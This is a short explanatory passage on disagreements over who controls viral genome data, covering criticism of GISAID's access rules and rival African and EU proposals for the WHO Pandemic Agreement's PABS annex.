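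People also disagree about who should control access to data. GISAID, a database that many scientists used to share COVID-19 genomes, requires users to register. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* accuses it of cutting off leading research projects without justification. A public body might be more accountable, but countries don't agree on which one they would trust. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) describes rival plans from African countries and the European Union, which differ on where to hold the data and on what terms others may use it. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed that negotiators still aim to finish the annex by May 2027.
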